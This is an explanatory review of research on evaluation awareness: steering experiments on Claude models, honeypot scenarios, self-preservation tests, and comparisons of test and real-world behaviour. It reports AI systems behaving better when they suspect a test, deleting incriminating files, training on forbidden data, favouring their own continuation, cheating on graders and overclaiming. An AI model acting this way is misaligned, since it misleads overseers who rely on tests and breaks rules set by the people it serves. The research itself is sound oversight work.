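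Anthropic chose the strength α by trial and error, looking for the largest visible effect that didn't noticeably degrade the model. This is a sensible way to find out whether a direction can affect behaviour, but it isn't designed to reproduce the model's internal state in real use. Suppose states sit at 10 along v during tests and at 2 in ordinary conversations. Subtracting 8 would move a test state to its position in use, but subtracting 20 would move it to −10, which natural inputs may never produce. Setting the position to its average in real conversations, as grafting does for password-locked models, would avoid this overshoot, though the rest of the state would still come from a test.

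### Sonnet 4.5 with and without steering

The main experiment used 100 honeypots, invented scenarios that give a model a motive and an opportunity for misconduct. In one, the model works for a company and learns that a compliance scan will expose what it has done, but a maintenance window lets it delete the files without leaving a record. Anthropic also used one test on research sabotage, one on financial crime, and 50 longer scenarios in which another model acts as an auditor.

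| Test | Stated awareness without steering | Misconduct without steering | Misconduct with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the direction |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent |
| Financial crime | 10% | 0% | 0% |

All 14 directions reduced stated test awareness in the honeypots, but under most of them the model misbehaved in only 0 to 5 per cent of cases. Even when steered, Sonnet 4.5 did better than the older Claude Sonnet 4 without steering, which misbehaved in about 11 per cent of the honeypots and over 40 per cent of the sabotage scenarios. An earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to steering, and under some directions it misbehaved in the honeypots more often than Sonnet 4. Anthropic infers that training improved the model's behaviour partly through test awareness and partly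 in other ways.

Pushing a model's states hard in any direction might make it behave badly. To check this, Anthropic repeated the honeypots with ten random features, scaled to the same size as the other features. The random features reduced stated awareness less and produced no misconduct. If each was tested on all 100 prompts, there was no misconduct in 1,000 attempts. General disturbance would then be very unlikely to produce misconduct in 8 of 100 attempts, even as the highest of 14 results.

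The random features are an imperfect control, though. Anthropic did not scale the four directions from prompt pairs to the size of the features, so the random features are not matched to them in size. A random feature may also have little to do with how the model handles a story about a company and its files, so removing a feature that does matter to such stories could confuse the model more than removing a random one of equal size. A stricter control would use features that affect the model's answers just as much but are unrelated to tests.

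The sabotage result is weaker than the honeypot result. Finding no misconduct in 50 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6 per cent, so one or two cases under steering may not reflect a real increase.

In the longer scenarios, removing the "fake or suspicious content" feature or the fictional-scenario direction increased several kinds of concerning behaviour significantly more than removing random features did. The steered model mostly went along with harmful instructions and leading scenarios, and did not start pursuing harmful goals of its own.

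### What the later system cards report

When Anthropic steered away test awareness in Opus 4.6, it found modest increases in misuse and in cooperation with harmful system prompts (an operator's standing instructions to a model), with limited effects on other tests. Anthropic took the increases to suggest that the model might assist with harmful misuse somewhat more in realistic use than in its tests. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2*, a commentary that quotes these results, accepts that awareness was not yet distorting the evaluations much.

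Anthropic also ran a suppression experiment on Claude Mythos Preview, and the card covers awareness that the model does not state. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that 7.6 per cent of turns in the behavioural audits showed some form of awareness, mostly unstated. One tool that translates internal states into words produced "this appears to be a simulated AI safety evaluation" when neither the model's reasoning nor its answer mentioned a test. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Sonnet 5 states its awareness significantly more often than earlier models, but that this had shown "only modest behavioral effects".

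For Anthropic's most recent models, an investigator with interpretability tools examines each audit transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal readouts connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice. The share of transcripts scoring 6 or more was 32 per cent for Opus 5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1, 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 43 per cent for Mythos 5.2.

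These figures can't be compared directly with the 7.6 per cent for Mythos Preview, which is a share of turns, not of whole transcripts. If each turn independently had a 7.6 per cent chance of showing awareness, about 42 per cent of seven-turn transcripts would contain at least one such turn. The two measures also use different criteria.

In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, posted to the forum LessWrong on 12 November 2026, cheema (2026) criticises the Mythos 5.2 card for measuring evaluation awareness but giving little or no estimate of how much it changes behaviour, or in which direction. cheema also argues that the card's wording leaves it unclear how common the awareness is.

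The scoring scale cannot show whether test awareness changed the model's choice. A score of 6 requires a link between the two, but a judge who reads that the model "treats this as a test" just before it refuses cannot tell whether it would have refused anyway. Awareness that leaves choices unchanged is harmless for prediction, but if 43 per cent of transcripts contain a choice that would have gone the other way in use, the audit is close to worthless. To find out which is closer to the truth, researchers need to compare behaviour with and without the awareness. Steering is one way to attempt this comparison.

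### Three readings of a rise in misconduct

When steering makes a model behave worse, the most worrying explanation is that the original model behaves the same way in use. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research treats the Sonnet 4.5 result as what we should expect if good behaviour depends causally on test awareness.

Some evidence for this comes from runs without steering. Anthropic ran the earlier snapshot ten times on each honeypot and measured four of the features. In runs where the model didn't mention a test, the features predicted misconduct slightly better than chance, even when measured on the prompt alone. So these features vary with behaviour on natural inputs too, although they explain very little of the difference between runs.

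A rise could also occur because the direction carries something besides test awareness. Suppose that e is a direction for awareness, c is a perpendicular direction for moral caution, both of length 1, and researchers have found

v = 0.8e + 0.6c.

The vector v detects test awareness fairly well, but subtracting 10v removes 6 units of caution along with 8 units of awareness. If the steered model then deletes the files, the reason may be the lost caution, which the model would still have when a real customer used it.

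Anthropic thinks this possibility is less likely, because neither the prompt pairs nor the features refer to good or bad behaviour. That argument is fair for the prompt pairs but less convincing for features with labels such as "lessons or tests from fate or God". A model also needs a sense of "fake or suspicious content" for more than spotting tests. An assistant in real use should be suspicious of a forged invoice or a customer who claims to be a police chemist. A model that has lost this suspicion would go along with harmful instructions more readily, which is the kind of misconduct that increased most clearly in Sonnet 4.5's longer scenarios and in Opus 4.6.

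In a milder version of the first explanation, awareness and caution are separate, but awareness triggers caution. Anthropic notes that recognising a test might remind the model of its ethical principles. The steering result would then still be evidence about behaviour in use, because a customer's request might not remind the model of those principles.

The last possibility is that steering damaged the model. A classifier removed transcripts full of nonsense, but a model can write fluently and still reason badly. In the maintenance-window scenario, the steered model worked through its routine tasks and deleted the incriminating files without discussing whether it should, which is unusual even for models that misbehave without steering. Anthropic suggests that it may have taken every available action without much thought, or that its reasoning had deteriorated. Another transcript fits the damage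 explanation less well, because the model understood the rule it broke. With the "fake or suspicious content" feature removed, it trained a system on forbidden user data while noting that this violated the policy. This suggests that it had become less cautious, or that it would do the same in use.

The explanations make different predictions in experiments that researchers could run.

| Check | Steering shows conduct in use | The direction carried caution or suspicion | Steering damaged the model |
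|---|---|---|---|
| Steer on real requests that the model doesn't take for tests | Little change | More harmful compliance | More errors of every kind |
| Ask the steered model to spot forged emails and judge misconduct | Little change | Worse | Worse, and so are unrelated tasks |
| Remove the part of the direction that overlaps with caution and suspicion, then steer again | The rise remains | The rise disappears | The rise may remain |
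| Make the test more realistic, without steering | A similar rise | No rise | No rise |

Steering the model on real requests is probably the most useful check. If the model already believes that a request is real, steering against a direction that carries only test awareness should barely change its behaviour. Steering too strongly could complicate the result, so researchers would need to try several strengths. They would also need some way of knowing which requests the model believes are real.

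Both causes may also contribute. Reduced test awareness might account for 4 points of a rise from 0 to 9 per cent, and lost caution for the other 5. The published Sonnet 4.5 results are not enough to determine the proportions.

### When suppression makes a model look better

Removing test awareness doesn't always increase bad behaviour. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models favour themselves when advising on a software upgrade. Each of 1,000 scenarios gives benchmark scores for a current system and a possible replacement, which scores up to 5 percentage points higher on average. The model answers twice, once as the current system and once as the replacement. The self-preservation rate is the share of scenarios in which the model recommends keeping the current system when answering as that system,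 but recommends the upgrade when answering as the replacement.

The rate for Qwen3-30B-Thinking, an open-weight reasoning model, fell from 33.2 per cent to 22.4 per cent when the researchers suppressed its evaluation awareness. On the first explanation, the model would favour itself less in real use than in the test, perhaps because it recognises the test scenario as a story about an AI facing shutdown and acts out that role.

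The fall is hard to interpret, partly because the model's ordinary score varied so much. The standard deviation across five runs was 14 points, more than the fall itself. If there were also five suppressed runs and they varied as much, the difference would be only about 1.2 standard errors, which chance could easily produce.

Damage to the model could also explain the lower score. A model that answered both questions at random would have a 50 per cent chance of keeping the old system in the first role and a 50 per cent chance of replacing it in the second, so it would score 25 per cent. Researchers can check for this by looking for the opposite pattern, in which the model argues against itself in both roles. Migliarini and colleagues call this pattern extremely rare in ordinary runs, but random answers would produce it in 25 per cent of scenarios. Damage that only cut the model's reasoning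 short would probably have raised the score, because switching off reasoning in a smaller Qwen model raised it from 41.6 to 85.6 per cent.

The direction of the effect also differs across other studies. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, used linear probes to find awareness directions in several open-weight models, then steered the models towards and away from them. The effects on safety-related behaviour varied in size and direction from model to model. Donnelly and colleagues also mention work by Knecht and others, in which adding or deleting statements of awareness in a model's written reasoning had at most small effects on its answers.

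### Models whose behaviour in use is known

Nobody knows in advance how an ordinary model behaves when it is sure that it isn't being tested. Researchers can get round this by training a model to behave differently in tests and in use, then checking whether steering recovers the behaviour it was trained to show in use. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes work on several such models, prompted partly by an interest similar to Anthropic's.

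In the main example, Hua and colleagues trained a model to add type hints (optional labels in Python code) only when it is being evaluated. They also taught it that any contact with a certain fictional company means it is being evaluated. Steering the model towards "deployment" reduced the type hints. The team knew how the model behaved in deployment, so they could tell that steering had moved it towards that behaviour.

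Type hints have no moral content, so a loss of caution can't explain the result. The result is therefore good evidence that a direction for test awareness can be found and removed. For the same reason, the experiment can't show whether removing such a direction from an ordinary model also removes caution. It would be useful to repeat the experiment with a model that behaves well in both tests and real use, because any misconduct under steering would then be a false alarm.

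A difference in behaviour that researchers trained into a model may not work like one that arose by itself. In password-locked models, the difference was easier to remove when it was added late in training, and the same may be true here.

Donnelly and colleagues built a model to check whether researchers can detect unstated test awareness. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents about a family of models that put the symbol § in an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training then stopped it from discussing tests in its reasoning. The symbol therefore labels each answer by whether the model believed it was being evaluated. The team tried ten linear probes, 22 readouts from a method that translates internal states into likely words, and a model trained to answer questions about another model's states. They built all of these from the original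 Qwen model, so none contained information about what the symbol meant. None of them reliably recovered the label.

This matters for the 43 per cent figure for Mythos 5.2, which also depends on reading awareness from internal states. Anthropic's investigator may have better tools, and a larger model may represent awareness more clearly, but nobody can check because no comparable label exists for Mythos.

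The trained model recognises exam questions much more readily than safety tests. When the prompt identified it as one of the invented models, it produced the symbol on 99.7 per cent of questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test, but on only 5.0 per cent of harmful requests from HarmBench. Telling it that it was being evaluated raised the HarmBench rate to 94.3 per cent. In scenarios that give an agent a chance to misbehave, which are the closest to Anthropic's honeypots, the same statement raised the rate only from 0.2 to 0.4 per cent. The label is therefore least useful in the scenarios where developers most need it. The model either did not accept the statement there or did not connect it with the symbol.

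The symbol also appeared in 7.7 per cent of answers to real users' conversations, without any added prompt. If ordinary models sometimes take real users for testers too, then even perfect suppression would give the wrong prediction. Let p be the share of relevant situations in use where the model suspects a test. Then

misconduct in use = p × (rate when it suspects a test) + (1 − p) × (rate when it doesn't).

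Suppose a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test, misbehaves in 9 per cent of cases when it doesn't, and suspects a test in a third of the real situations that resemble the honeypots. It would misbehave in 6 per cent of all such real situations, while the steered model's rate would be 9 per cent, which is too high by half. The share of real situations in which the model suspects a test may well be high for flagrantly harmful requests, since those are rare in ordinary use and common in tests.

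### Telling the model that it is a test

A developer can also change the prompt instead of the model. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) adds only one line to the start of the prompt: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." The environment is a honeypot in which a model can take a forbidden shortcut.

| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
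|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The experiment shows that Fable 5.2 cheats much less in this environment when it reads that line. It does not edit the model's weights or intervene on its internal computation, so the result can't come from damage to the model or from something else a direction might carry. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, so the result is relevant to the card that cheema criticised.

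Predicting how Fable 5.2 behaves in use requires a further inference, because the line adds suspicion and the developer wants to know what the model does without any. If the model already half suspected a test in the 34 per cent condition, it may cheat more often than that in use, but the experiment didn't measure this. The author calls the work very tentative. It covers one rather obvious honeypot, and the author chose this line because it was the most telling of several from an earlier post.

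Across the author's whole set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 per cent of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30 per cent. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task whose scoring happened to have exploitable flaws, and the author's impression was that it lies, overclaims and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does. If so, Fable 5.2 scored better on the honeypots partly because they are recognisable. The comparison again relies on one ordinary task, and the author has become less sure of the original interpretation since publishing it.

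Developers can also rewrite a test to look less like one. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* describes a method by Xiong and colleagues that uses a probe to score how test-like a prompt is, then shortens the prompt and removes labels and formatting while keeping its meaning. With the rewritten prompts, which looked more like real use, deception fell by an average of 25.49 per cent and honesty rose by 12.63 per cent. Shorter, plainer prompts might also be easier to answer honestly, whether or not they look like tests.

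### Comparing tests with real use

The most direct check is to look at what the original model does in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, which studies agents that run into a warning, a restriction or an obstacle during a long task. They compared how often each model made the safe choice in evaluations and in production (real use) when it faced comparable decisions.

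All six models did worse in the evaluations. The gap was largest for the models that most often misstated what the evaluation was measuring. When Hsu and Arnesen then changed the prompts, telling the agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the correct objective of the evaluation and telling it an incorrect one moved its success rate substantially in opposite directions.

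An agent that believes a test measures persistence might work around a restriction that it would respect for a customer. Removing that awareness would make the agent safer, and a developer who expected steering to increase misconduct would draw the wrong conclusion from finding no increase. "Test awareness" may be too coarse a variable, because it covers both recognising a test of honesty and recognising a test of persistence, which have different effects.

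The line that changed Fable 5.2's behaviour included the statement that the benchmark "measures agent behaviour", which comes close to naming the objective as well as announcing a test. The two results are therefore compatible. Rerunning the Fable experiment with a line that mentions only a test would show whether the hint about the objective made the difference.

Production comparisons have their own weaknesses. Researchers have to decide which real situations are comparable with the test, and real restrictions may be easier to recognise or less tempting to get round than invented ones. The comparison also comes after release, too late to help the developer decide whether to release that model.

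OpenAI's Deployment Simulation tries to provide similar evidence earlier. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes how the method takes real conversations with a recent model, removes identifying details, and has the new model continue them. The new model has little reason to suspect a test, because its weights and internal states are unchanged and the inputs come from actual users. But those users were talking to the older model. People may ask a more capable model for different things, and conversations shaped by the older model's replies may never arise with the new one. Outside evaluators usually can't run this check because, as OpenAI points out, companies can rarely share private conversations.

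A developer with data from real conversations could also use it to test the steering method. Before release, the developer would use a steered model to predict a rate of misconduct, then compare it with the rate in similar situations after release. If these predictions were consistently closer than those from ordinary tests, there would be some reason to trust the method, regardless of what the steering direction turned out to contain. This test wouldn't work for the most serious kinds of misconduct, which are too rare to measure a rate.

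### Injected concepts and introspection

Researchers have also altered internal states to find out whether models can introspect, meaning whether they can report on their own internal states. Asking a model what it is thinking doesn't settle this, because it has learned from human writing how people describe their thoughts. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic used concept injection, which puts a known content into the model so that there is a right answer to compare with its report:

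1. Find a direction for a concept by comparing the model's state on a word with its average state on other words.
2. Add that direction to the model's state while asking whether it notices an injected thought.
3. Count a success only if the model says that it notices something, before it has named the concept, and then names it correctly.

The model must report the injection first, because otherwise it could notice that it kept writing about the sea, for example, and infer from its own words that someone had injected that concept. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 per cent of the time. It almost never reported an injected thought when there was none. The model didn't notice weak injections, and very strong ones made its answers incoherent, so the result depends on the injection strength, as it does in steering.

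This supports the claim that Opus 4.1 can sometimes detect and name an injected concept. It doesn't establish that the unaltered model can report on its normal states. An injected direction is unrelated to the conversation, so a model might detect it with a mechanism that responds to anomalies and has no role in ordinary thought. Lindsey acknowledges that the setting is unnatural and that it is unclear how the results carry over to normal conditions.

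In another of Lindsey's experiments, which is closer to an ordinary situation, the researcher writes an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's own answer and asks whether it meant to say that. The model normally answers that the word was an accident. If the researcher injects the concept of bread into the model's states from *before* the word appeared, the model more often answers that it intended the word and makes up a reason for it. The text is identical in both cases, so the answer must depend partly on the model's earlier internal states. Without an injection, the model may still call "bread" an accident merely because the word doesn't fit the sentence. A harder test without injection would use words that fit equally well, some chosen by the model and some by the researcher, and check whether the model can identify the ones it chose.
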